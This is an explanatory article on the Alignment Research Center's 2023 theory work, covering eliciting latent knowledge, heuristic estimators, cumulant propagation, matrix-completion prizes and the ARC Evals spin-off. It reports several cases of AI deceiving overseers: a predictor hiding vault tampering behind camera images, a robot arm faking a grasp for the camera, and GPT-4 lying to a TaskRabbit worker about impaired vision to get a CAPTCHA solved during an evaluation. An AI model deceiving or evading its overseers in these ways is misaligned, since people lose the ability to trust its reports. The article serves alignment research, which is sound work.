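# The Alignment Research Center's theory work in 2023

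## The Alignment Research Center and its theory team in 2023

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. Paul Christiano founded it in April 2021 after about four years at OpenAI, where he led the language model alignment team and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to train it towards the outputs they prefer. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) wrote that the new organisation would work on "intent alignment", which means training powerful models to be helpful and honest when they might otherwise try to manipulate people.

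For most of 2023 ARC housed two teams that had little to do with each other. Christiano led the theory team, which did mathematics. The other team, ARC Evals, tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, and in December it became a separate non-profit called METR.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) theory team works mostly on paper. ARC explains on its website that the team is unsatisfied with an algorithm if anyone can tell a plausible story about how it eventually breaks down. This standard lets a few people get through many ideas quickly, because they can discard most of them without writing any code. ARC admits that the team may therefore miss strategies that would work because of some structure that real networks happen to have. A good year's work can also consist largely of finding out what will not work.

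### The diamond in the vault

The team's central problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it internally believes, even where humans cannot check the answer. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in a December 2021 report, using the example of a diamond in a vault.

An AI system guards the diamond by operating the vault's machinery. One part of the system, a neural network called the predictor, takes in the current situation and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's cameras will show afterwards. People look at the predicted images and approve the plan if the diamond still appears to be in place. This works for simple plans. But a plan may be long and in a form that no person can follow, and some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the cameras keep showing a picture of it, so the predicted images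 would show nothing wrong.

To get those images right, the predictor has probably had to model the tampering. If so, the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, contain the information that the diamond is gone. "Knowledge" here need only mean that the information is there. The images do not show that the diamond is gone, because the tampering makes them identical to images of a safe diamond.

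Training the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" requires correct answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand. In those situations, two different ways of answering get the same score. The model can report what its own internal representation implies about the diamond, or it can give the answer that a person watching the cameras would reach. These answers differ only when the cameras mislead the person, and nobody can label those cases correctly, so the training data doesn't favour the honest answer.

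Adding cameras helps up to a point. Eric Neyman, then a researcher at ARC, described a toy case from OpenAI in which a robot arm was supposed to learn to grasp a ball but instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. A second camera at a different angle would fix that. In *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) had some sympathy for the common view that better oversight of this sort will be enough, but thought it far from guaranteed, since a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to exploit any remaining loopholes. Xu described the limiting case to Filan (2023), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, as one surviving human, shut in a box with access to every sensor ever made, who still could not tell whether everyone else was alive.

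If the images are the same in both cases, the difference must lie in how the network arrives at them, which led the team to look for formal explanations of network behaviour. Normally the predictor outputs a picture of a diamond because a diamond is there. After the theft, it does so because of the tampering. A method that could tell these two reasons apart would catch the theft without anyone having to know beforehand what tampering looks like, but it would need a definition of "reason" that a computer can work with. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into something humans can understand, usually aims at informal understanding. Christiano (2023), in *Formalizing Explanations of Neural Network Behaviors*, objected that this makes its results hard to evaluate and raises doubts about whether the approach will scale. Formal proofs are precise, but he considered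 proofs about such networks far out of reach. The team therefore wanted arguments that a machine can verify, like proofs, but that support only estimates, which later arguments may revise. A heuristic estimator is the hypothetical algorithm that would turn such arguments into numbers.

### The year in order

Christiano, Neyman and Xu had published their first paper on this idea, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, in late 2022. ARC's blog post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* set out its three-step plan at that point. The plan was first to make precise what counts as an explanation, second to find sufficiently specific explanations for the behaviours that matter, and third to check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. ARC expected significant progress within six months because it had some intuition for why the first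 and third steps should be possible. It had no simple argument that the second should be possible, and called that step the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

In February 2023 Christiano gave a short talk on mechanistic anomaly detection, the intended use of these explanations, at a two-day workshop in San Francisco for about 80 machine learning researchers. Later in the first half of the year, ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems that had come up in the research, both about filling in the missing entries of a matrix.

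The Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, published on 12 June, gives the clearest picture of the team that year. It had three permanent members: Christiano, Xu and Jacob Hilton, who holds a PhD in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on interpretability, among other things. Up to three temporary members worked alongside them at any one time. The permanent team had grown by one in about a year and a half. When ARC announced its previous hiring round in early 2022, in *ARC is hiring!*, its research staff consisted of Christiano and Xu, and it hoped to add one or two people within months.

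What ARC wanted from applicants had changed too. In 2022 it had looked for people who would enjoy proposing algorithms and counterexamples of the kind in the ELK report. By June 2023 the research was running into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and ARC had more need of people with a strong theoretical background in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had ever worked on alignment. The selection process reflected this:

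- a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles
- a 30-minute phone call on non-technical matters
- a one-day interview at the office

Most salaries ranged from $150,000 to $400,000, as in 2022. ARC offered full-time jobs and visiting positions of one to three months. The visits served as extended trials, and ARC expected to ask about half of the visitors to stay. It thought it could hire people directly into full-time jobs only if their research record was easy to assess. New arrivals would mostly work alone on a problem, with a check-in perhaps twice a week, and would join a weekly meeting where the group often argued about what to work on next. The post drew some criticism on the LessWrong forum, including from a reader who found the 2022 paper confusing and saw it as ARC's main advertisement for its conceptual work.

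Applications were to stay open until at least the end of August. In January 2024 ARC updated the post to say that it had paused hiring and expected to reopen in the second half of that year. People could still express interest, but ARC did not plan to process anything until then.

Neyman had been a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Columbia University, and he dates his first internship at ARC to 2022. ARC did not count him among its permanent members in June 2023. In the talk with the robot arm, dated 9 December, he introduced himself as a theoretical researcher at ARC. Either he had taken a permanent post since June, or he was speaking as a temporary member.

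In the June post, ARC also promised that "over the coming weeks" it would publish an update on its progress and current focus, and that its research staff would hold a public question-and-answer session. Neither appeared on ARC's blog. In its index of posts, the next entry after the hiring announcement is the notice of the prize results, which Christiano published on 20 December.

The team did speak in public in the meantime. Xu's interview with Filan, released on 27 July, discussed anomaly detection and the objections to it at length. On 16 August Christiano spoke for an hour at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley, having warned in the abstract that the talk would mainly motivate a research direction and a set of questions rather than present results. Neyman's talk in December briefly introduced the same programme. Outside mathematicians could learn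 a good deal about ARC's goals from these appearances, but very little about its progress.

The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results*, published on 20 December, reported that nobody had fully solved either problem. Christiano also explained, in a few dense paragraphs, which properties the team no longer expected a heuristic estimator to have. He described refining its goals for estimators as one of ARC's main activities of the year. He advised most readers to wait for a more extensive research update, which he now expected the following year.

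The blog's next post, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Hilton, 2024), appeared six months later, on 25 June 2024, and presented the research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. The paper on the 2023 work followed in October 2024, about sixteen months after ARC had promised an update within weeks. For 2023 itself, the written record of results is one short post, which ARC did not expect to mean much to readers without a lot of context.

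### The separation of ARC Evals

Most people who heard of ARC in 2023 heard of its evaluations team, not its theory team. Beth Barnes had come from OpenAI in 2022 to start the evaluations team. She wrote in an early job advertisement that it was building tests of what advanced models can do and would in future build tests of how well aligned they are. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that it had asked ARC to test GPT-4, then its newest model, for abilities such as gathering resources and copying itself. During the tests, with researchers supervising, GPT-4 got a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have impaired vision. ARC concluded that the versions of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's Claude it had tested did not appear able to replicate on their own and become hard to shut down.

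None of this depended on the theory team's mathematics. The two groups did separate work and shared an organisation largely for convenience.

On 19 September 2023, ARC Evals announced in *ARC Evals is spinning out from ARC* that it planned to become a standalone organisation in the coming months. On 4 December, *ARC Evals is now METR* introduced its new name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, and described the separation as the end of an "incubation period" at ARC. The phrase suggests that ARC had been a temporary home for the evaluations work and does not imply a quarrel.

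The split changed what the name ARC referred to more than it changed the research. After the evaluators left, ARC was just the theory team, and its home page now directs anyone looking for ARC Evals to METR. The two organizations have since grown at very different rates. In August 2026, METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. ARC's staff list that September included five full-time researchers.

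### Christiano's departure and return

Christiano left for government a few months after the split. On 16 April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST. Hilton later led ARC, and his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, lists him as executive director.

On 4 August 2026 Christiano announced that he was back as executive director, with Hilton staying on as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) said he planned to spend most of the next six months on the research agenda while still working one day a week for the government institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agenda is recognisably the one from 2023. It aims to find mechanistic explanations for what neural networks do, then use them to detect and correct misalignment.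 He called it the most promising single backup plan in case more conventional methods break down.

The theory team's membership has mostly changed since 2023. In September 2026, the Alignment Research Center listed Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer as its full-time researchers. The list did not include Xu or Neyman.

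## What a heuristic estimator is and how ARC tried to build one

Mathematicians can often estimate a quantity well without proving anything about it. For example, they can estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x being prime has no bearing on whether x + 2 is prime, then both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) borrows this example from the mathematician Terence Tao to introduce the rule in its title, which is that someone who knows nothing about how two quantities are related should estimate the expected value of their product as the product of their expected values.

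The guess can be revised. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. Sometimes a correction invalidates the estimate. The same uncorrected reasoning predicts N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in each pair must be even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

A heuristic argument is a formal, machine-readable version of such a remark. A heuristic estimator, written G(Y | Π), is a hypothetical efficient algorithm that takes an expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate of Y. The main open problem in the 2022 paper was whether a good estimator exists, and ARC's work in 2023 started from that question.

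### An example with square roots

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, which describes work done mostly in 2023, gives a small example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Someone who has not calculated the roots can only guess 4.5 for each digit, the average of 0 to 9. Given no arguments, the estimator G should therefore return 20 × 4.5 = 90.

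Now suppose an argument computes √101 = 10.049875…, whose sixth decimal digit is 5. The estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second argument shows that the sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4, and the estimate returns to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. Given all twenty computations, G should return the exact sum, 78.

The first digit moves the estimate by only half a point because G updates that one term of the sum and leaves its estimates of the other nineteen unchanged. A Monte Carlo estimate, which generalises from random samples, would have multiplied the 5 by twenty and returned 100. Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator that avoids generalising this way. If a program outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it very probably outputs 1 on nearly all of them, but the test doesn't show why. The result would be the same if someone had scrambled the program's code beyond recognition. Christiano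 and colleagues thought that a deduction from the program's structure shows why, although they could not define the difference formally.

Like a proof checker, G only evaluates the arguments it is given and does not search for others. If one of them proves that Y lies between two bounds, G's estimate should lie there too. Unlike a proof checker, G always returns a number, even without a complete proof. A valid proof also settles a question regardless of what other arguments are added, but heuristic arguments can push an estimate in opposite directions, so G has to combine all of them.

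G also resembles a conditional expectation, the average of a random quantity given that some event has occurred, but Y is not random. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, and the guess of 4.5 reflects only that the guesser has not worked it out. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1.

The arguments in Π need not make sense to people, unlike the explanations sought in mechanistic interpretability, so they could cover behaviour that has no compact explanation in human terms. ARC also hopes to avoid the strong assumptions about how networks represent information that current interpretability techniques tend to rely on.

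### What G should satisfy

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates (linearity).
- For any proof that Y is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever else is in Π (respect for proofs).
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
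- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six. Even linearity easily fails. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds anyone has proved, and let A and B be two complicated quantities that each equal 0 or 1. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. If nobody can prove anything more about them, the estimator returns ½ for each product, and the four estimates add up to 2 instead of 1.

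No estimator could guarantee that each new argument brings the estimate closer to the truth, so ARC did not include this as a seventh property. In the square-root example, the first digit moves the estimate from 90 to 90.5, away from the true total of 78, even though the argument is valid.

### Passing estimates through a circuit

To make the problem concrete, ARC studied circuits, which apply a fixed sequence of operations to their inputs. In the version it studied most closely, each operation, called a gate, adds or multiplies two earlier values, and the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the circuit's average output without sampling.

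Mean propagation goes through the gates in order and stores an estimated mean for each. It adds the two input means at an addition gate, which introduces no error, and multiplies them at a multiplication gate, which is right only if the two values are uncorrelated. For an input z with mean 0 and variance 1, it estimates the mean of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true answer is 1 because z is correlated with itself. Even so, Xu told Filan that this method probably does well on randomly initialised networks, where correlations have no preferred direction.

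Covariance propagation also tracks the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two vary together. It computes the mean of a product as the product of the means plus the covariance, which for z² gives 0 + 1 = 1. For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation returns 0. Covariance propagation adds the factors' covariance, which is 1 because both contain z₂, and returns the true average of 1.

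This correction brings a new difficulty. To work out how a product varies with some third value, the algorithm needs to know how three values vary together, and it has stored only pairs. Covariance propagation gets round this by assuming that the three follow a joint normal distribution. Cumulant propagation tracks larger groups directly. The cumulant κ of a group of variables is the part of their joint behaviour that smaller groups do not account for. For one variable it is the mean, for two it is the covariance, and for three it is the last term in

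E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]Cov(Y,Z) + E[Y]Cov(X,Z) + E[Z]Cov(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

The algorithm sets every cumulant that it does not track to 0, which is a more general form of the presumption of independence. A heuristic argument is a list of groups worth tracking. Tracking all covariances in a circuit takes time proportional to the square of the number of gates, and larger groups take far longer, so a short, well-chosen list saves a lot of computation.

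Christiano and colleagues found that tracking higher cumulants kept improving the estimates in practice, but they did not report the experiments. They also could not formally explain why the method was better than nothing, and it is easy to construct circuits on which covariance propagation is worse.

### Squares with a negative average

They say cumulant propagation has every property on the list except respect for proofs. The failure is glaring, because it can return a negative estimate for the average of a square.

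Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the algorithm has computed Cov(X,Y) and Cov(Y,Z) to be 0.9. It has not tracked Cov(X,Z), so it uses 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2. Zero was a poor guess because X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, so they must be correlated with each other. A guess of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 would have given +0.42.

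For covariances, the algorithm can avoid the problem by tracking every pair or by filling the gaps with better guesses, and either takes only moderately more time. For higher cumulants, ARC knew of no remedy without an exponential slowdown. In one example, X has variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, and the algorithm does not track the sixth cumulant. Setting the sixth cumulant to 0 gives an estimate below −8,000 for the average of (100X − X³)², which cannot be negative.

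Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would be a poor fix. It amounts to assuming that the untracked terms exactly cancel the tracked ones, which throws away the information in the tracked terms. A simple version also breaks linearity.

The same difficulty appears with the permanent of an n × n matrix, which adds up one product for each way of choosing n entries, one from every row and every column. If the matrix is positive semidefinite (a symmetric matrix B with vᵀBv ≥ 0 for every vector v), its permanent cannot be negative, but the sum of a few of the terms can be. ARC could improve on such a partial sum only when the chosen terms had a special structure. In circuits whose wires carry only 0 or 1, the algorithm can also return probabilities below 0 or above 1.

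They believed that an algorithm without these faults probably existed, and called finding it their current research priority.

### Progress by July 2023

Eight months later Xu told Filan that the first quarter of 2023 had been "a bit rough" and had produced little, but that work had sped up since. The team now had a formal statement of what a good estimator should do on bilinear circuits, in which all the gates are squares. Squares and addition are enough to build any product, because xy is half of (x + y)² − x² − y².

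The team also had an upgrade, reductant propagation, which tracks a quantity called a reductant instead of the cumulant. Xu said it was slightly better in various ill-defined ways and more accurate on most of the circuit distributions the team had tried. He rated the team's overall progress that year as about par.

The upgrade is hard to judge because Xu did not define a reductant or give any error figures, and ARC published very little about its results that year. The tests seem to have been modest. Staff wrote code to check an estimator's accuracy or to search randomly for counterexamples, and Xu doubted that this should be called experimental work.

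Xu expected the hardest part to be formalising heuristic arguments so that they can be found. Ordinary proofs already count as heuristic arguments, so a definition alone achieves little if the arguments are too long to find. Xu gave a one-in-seven chance that everything would work out roughly as planned within about five years.

Cumulant propagation has done better since then. Neyman reported in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that ARC had reorganised its research around outperforming random sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, counted a version of cumulant propagation among the group's best results. This version estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, more efficiently than sampling does, on average over random weights. Trained networks are harder, because training builds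 in structure that the default guesses miss.

### The unused AND gate

The better guess of 0.81 in the covariance example comes from the well-known principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the known facts. Filan asked why ARC did not simply do this everywhere.

Xu's main objection was that useless additions to a circuit would change the answer. For example, a circuit might output its two inputs, A and B, each of which is 1 with probability ½. Someone could then add an AND gate, C, which is 1 only when A and B both are, and leave its output unconnected. If the inputs are independent, C is 1 only a quarter of the time. A method that tries to make every wire as uncertain as possible would push C closer to ½ by raising the probabilities of A and B to perhaps 0.6 and making them correlated. Anyone could distort an estimate this way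 by adding idle gates. ARC wanted reasoning that runs forward from premises to conclusions, so that later computations cannot alter the premises.

A full joint distribution over the wires would avoid the problem in this example, because C adds no uncertainty once A and B are fixed. But Xu doubted that anyone could compute one. For some circuits, even working with the combinations of values that can occur is #P-hard, so it is thought to have no efficient solution. ARC's planned method of anomaly detection also needs estimates that no real distribution allows, such as A and B both being on while their AND is off. The team had tried several variants of maximum entropy and found none satisfying.

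### Selecting the convenient arguments

An estimator that accepts every valid argument is easy to mislead. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more. Someone who computes all twenty but reports only those nine brings the estimate to 109.5, even though every argument is correct and the true total is 78. Christiano and colleagues showed that for some infinite sums with a finite value, a one-sided choice of terms can push the estimate as high or as low as anyone likes.

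A debate between two sides does not solve the problem. In one counterexample, the quantity being estimated is the sum of a series. Each term is a positive weight, which shrinks along the series, multiplied by 2 with probability ⅓ or by −1 with probability ⅔. The terms are zero on average and the sum is finite. But each argument reveals one term, and the side arguing for a high total raises the estimate more on each turn than the other side lowers it, so the estimate grows without limit. Provable bounds don't help either. In another counterexample, the quantity always lies between −1 and 1, but its estimate can swing between those two values forever.

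In 2023, ARC proposed addressing this problem by giving the estimator the whole search as well as the arguments it produced. Someone had to look at all twenty digits to pick out nine large ones, and an estimator that receives everything they looked at will return 78. The searcher does not know a value before computing it, so Xu reasoned that no way of searching can be misleading on average if the default guesses are right on average.

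Filan saw a possible circularity, since ARC might need an AI to find the arguments it wanted to use to decide whether to trust that AI. Xu did not know how this would turn out. A larger risk is that ordinary quantities could have the same problem as the badly behaved ones in the counterexamples found so far. Christiano and colleagues conceded that this would call the entire project into question.

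### Does everything happen for a reason?

This approach assumes that there are arguments to find. If a network could show a striking regularity for no reason, G would keep returning the wrong estimate no matter how long anyone searched for an argument.

Mathematical experience gives some support for the assumption. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that prime numbers divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1. There is a heuristic explanation for this, though Christiano and colleagues thought nobody had recognised it until many decades later. They believed that most well-studied regularities now have a heuristic explanation, but this was an informal judgement, made without a definition of what counts as one.

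The explanation also has to be short. Checking every possible case is a valid argument, but it replaces one coincidence with a long list of smaller ones. Xu told Filan that ARC conjectured that there is an explanation roughly as long as the phenomenon itself.

Fermat's last theorem is a hard test of this. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For a fixed a and values of b no larger than a, the number of sums aⁿ + bⁿ in the range from aⁿ to 2aⁿ is a, and the number of perfect nth powers in that range is about (2^(1/n) − 1)a. If the sums and powers are presumed independent, the expected number of solutions for that value of a is (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2).

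Adding this up over every a gives only a 2.8% chance of any solution for fourth powers, before corrections, and much less for higher powers. But for cubes, the terms shrink only as fast as 1/a, so their sum grows without limit. The estimator should therefore assign probability 1 to there being solutions, but there are none.

This is because solutions for cubes would not be independent. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution arises from smaller ones in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

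So there is an explanation, but it is essentially the proof for cubes, which is long. The absence of solutions is also not very surprising at first. The simple estimate predicts only about three solutions among numbers up to a million, and the probability of finding none is about 5%. One would have to check far more numbers before the absence became surprising enough to need such a long explanation. Xu told Filan that the argument "almost didn't fit", and was unsure whether the case counted for or against the conjecture.

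The simple estimate did better with a related equation. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the heuristic predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in 2025, ARC tried to state the assumption as a conjecture precise enough to refute. The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. According to the paper's forum version, ARC had formulated its conjecture in 2023.

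It concerns reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits, where the output always determines the input. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit matched inputs to outputs at random, each of these would have a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing such an output, so about 2ⁿ of them would be expected to do so, and the chance that none did would be roughly e^(−2ⁿ). Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

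ARC conjectured that every circuit with the property has some such structure, and that the structure can be pointed out in a short message. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm that reads a circuit and a string of advice and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length would make the algorithm accept, while for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice would.

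If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists consider false. The weaker version lets the algorithm accept some circuits that have suspicious structure but lack the property.

An earlier formulation, about circuits that output 1 on every input, had failed for uninteresting reasons. Many random circuits give the same output on every input, and the algorithm could have succeeded by testing a few inputs without using the advice.

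In March 2025, Glauber De Bona proved in *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. The conjecture is therefore a stronger claim than it looks, but the proof does not settle whether it is true.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that if the conjecture were refuted, it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. Yet by 2025 it had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time. In 2026, ARC still described the underlying principle as one of the oldest parts of its agenda. It also said that it did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

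## Properties of estimators that the 2023 results cast doubt on

Even if every regularity has a short explanation, ARC still needed a rule for turning explanations into estimates. Nobody had defined good heuristic reasoning, so the team had no definition to check such a rule against. Instead, it listed properties that a sensible estimator should have, and for each one looked for a fast algorithm with that property or for evidence that none exists. Evidence that none exists was also useful, because it suggested that the team had asked for too much.

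Two properties from the 2022 list remained at the end of 2023. Linearity means that estimates add up as the quantities do. Respect for proofs means that proving a quantity is at least 0 can keep its estimate at 0 or above. Together, these properties constrain estimates too little. If all anyone has proved about a quantity is that it lies between 0 and 1, an estimate of 0.01 violates neither. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), described an algorithm that has both properties when it estimates how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1. The algorithm lists the constraints that the properties place on its estimates, then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find numbers that satisfy them all. But an argument that carries no information can still change its estimates.

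In 2023 ARC therefore tried to strengthen the requirement that estimators respect proofs, so that no square would ever get a negative estimate. It also tried to add a requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Both attempts ran into computational obstacles.

### Filling in a matrix

Cumulant propagation can give a negative estimate for the average of a square, which is impossible, when two covariances are known to be 0.9 and it uses 0 for a third. Let the covariance matrix B of X, Y and Z have rows (1, 0.9, x), (0.9, 1, 0.9) and (x, 0.9, 1), where x is the missing entry. For a vector v, the estimated average square of v₁X + v₂Y + v₃Z is vᵀBv. If x is 0 and v is (1, −√2, 1), the estimate is 4 − 3.6√2, or about −1.09. Any x from 0.62 to 1 makes B positive semidefinite (PSD), so no v gives a negative estimate.

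In early 2023 ARC hoped for a linear estimator G whose estimates of vᵀAAᵀv would be non-negative for every matrix A and vector v. The true value is never negative because it is the squared length of Aᵀv. Suppose that an argument computes m entries of AAᵀ. Because G is linear, its estimates of the individual entries determine its estimate for every v. That estimate is vᵀBv, where the matrix B contains the m known entries and G's guesses for the rest. It is non-negative for every v exactly when B is positive semidefinite (PSD), so G has to find a PSD completion of a partly filled matrix.

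Computing all of AAᵀ would avoid the guessing, but it takes longer. Each entry of an n × n product takes about n multiplications, so m entries take about nm. ARC wanted to fill in the remaining entries in roughly the same time. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 10,000 known entries, nm is ten million multiplications, while computing the whole product in the ordinary way takes about a billion.

In May 2023, ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions:

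- **Existence:** given m entries of an n × n matrix, including the diagonal, can an algorithm tell in time Õ(nm) whether the matrix has a PSD completion?
- **Approximate squaring:** given an n × n matrix A and m entries of AAᵀ, with m at least proportional to n, can an algorithm find in time Õ(nm) some PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ on those entries?

The symbol Õ means that logarithmic factors are ignored. In approximate squaring, a completion exists, since AAᵀ is one, and the only difficulty is finding one fast enough. ARC would also pay for a proof, under any hardness assumption from the literature, that no sufficiently fast algorithm exists.

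ARC allowed a small error ε, so an algorithm could treat a matrix B as PSD if vᵀBv was at least −ε for every v of length 1. ARC also required that the running time grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so that extra decimal places would add little time, and this requirement caused trouble.

Nobody solved either problem. In December the Alignment Research Center closed the contest and made three awards of $500. One went to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, and one to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the question to computing a particular matrix norm. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos shared the third for analyzing why high precision requires so much computation. Methods that repeatedly multiply a vector by a sparse matrix need little computation per step, but they need many more steps as ε shrinks. Repeatedly squaring the matrix converges much faster but fills in the zeros, so sparsity no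 longer reduces the computation. Christiano guessed that a running time polynomial in 1/ε was possible and a logarithmic one was not, and he expected even the polynomial version to be challenging.

It took about three weeks. Angell (2024), in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, treated both questions as semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems over PSD matrices with linear constraints. Each step of the algorithm needs only an approximate leading eigenvector of a sparse matrix, so steps are cheap, but their number grows as ε shrinks. The running times are

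- Õ(min{nm/ε, m/ε^(3/2)}) for existence
- Õ(n√m/ε² + min{nm/ε², m/ε^(5/2)}) for approximate squaring, using a compressed representation of the matrix.

If the nm terms dominate the running time, each extra decimal place of precision makes the existence test take ten times as long and approximate squaring a hundred times as long. In approximate squaring, Angell's output is always positive semidefinite, and ε measures how far it departs from the known entries. Angell thought the results somewhat supported ARC's suspicion that a solution needs either a polynomial dependence on precision or about n³ time. The results do not prove this, and ARC's pessimism about the original questions is still based on failed attempts and informal analysis.

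### One proof for every case

The other negative result from 2023 is a theorem Neyman proved about expressions that are never negative. Suppose π is a proof that an expression f(x) is at least 0 for every input x. ARC wanted the estimate G(f(x) | π) to be at least 0 for every x too. Neyman showed that no fast estimator can guarantee this and meet ARC's other requirements unless P = PP. The class PP includes the problem of deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. If P equalled PP, ordinary fast algorithms could solve that problem and every problem in NP, which very few complexity theorists believe is possible.

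The Alignment Research Center therefore weakened the requirement, so that the estimate for a particular x must be non-negative only if G also receives a proof about that x. ARC could keep respect for proofs, as stated above, because it concerns one expression at a time. ARC expected to relax the matrix requirement in the same way, so that G's estimate of vᵀAAᵀv must be non-negative only when G receives a proof for that v.

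In the 3 × 3 matrix, suppose G starts with x = 0 and receives a proof that the combination with v = (1, −√2, 1) has a non-negative average square. The smallest change consistent with the proof raises x to about 0.55. The matrix is still not PSD, since v = (1, −1.8, 1) now gives about −0.15. A proof for that vector raises x to 0.62, which makes the matrix PSD. A large matrix may have a great many such vectors, and G can keep giving a negative estimate for a square until someone submits an argument about that square.

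### Predictable errors

The weaker requirement made estimators easier to find, but ARC also needed a way to rule out bad ones. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which someone who expects, on average, to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

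They called the simplest formal version iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ contained in it,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, G estimates the sum of the digits as 90.5 after the argument about √101. It should also estimate that it will return 90.5 after the argument about √102, even though it will return 90. A more elaborate version, error orthogonality, requires that G's estimates of other quantities should not help it predict the error either.

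Both properties involve G estimating its own output, which made them hard to use. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that returns G(Y | Π′) whenever the input has the form G(Y | Π), without improving G's reasoning about anything else. The properties also give little help in designing G, because even the simplest equation they imply contains G's own code, which nobody has written yet.

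Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer G with an ordinary average. They chose a probability distribution D over expressions Y and a quantity X, called a predictor, that is easy to compute from Y. An estimator is X-accurate if the average over D of (Y − G(Y | Π))·X is 0. If X is the constant 1, the errors average to zero. An estimator is self-accurate if it is X-accurate when X is its own estimate, G(Y | Π).

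For example, let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average and is self-accurate. But its error is 2c₁, which anyone who knows c₁ can predict, so the estimate is not c₁-accurate. More generally, if an estimator is not X-accurate, adding some multiple of X reduces its average squared error.

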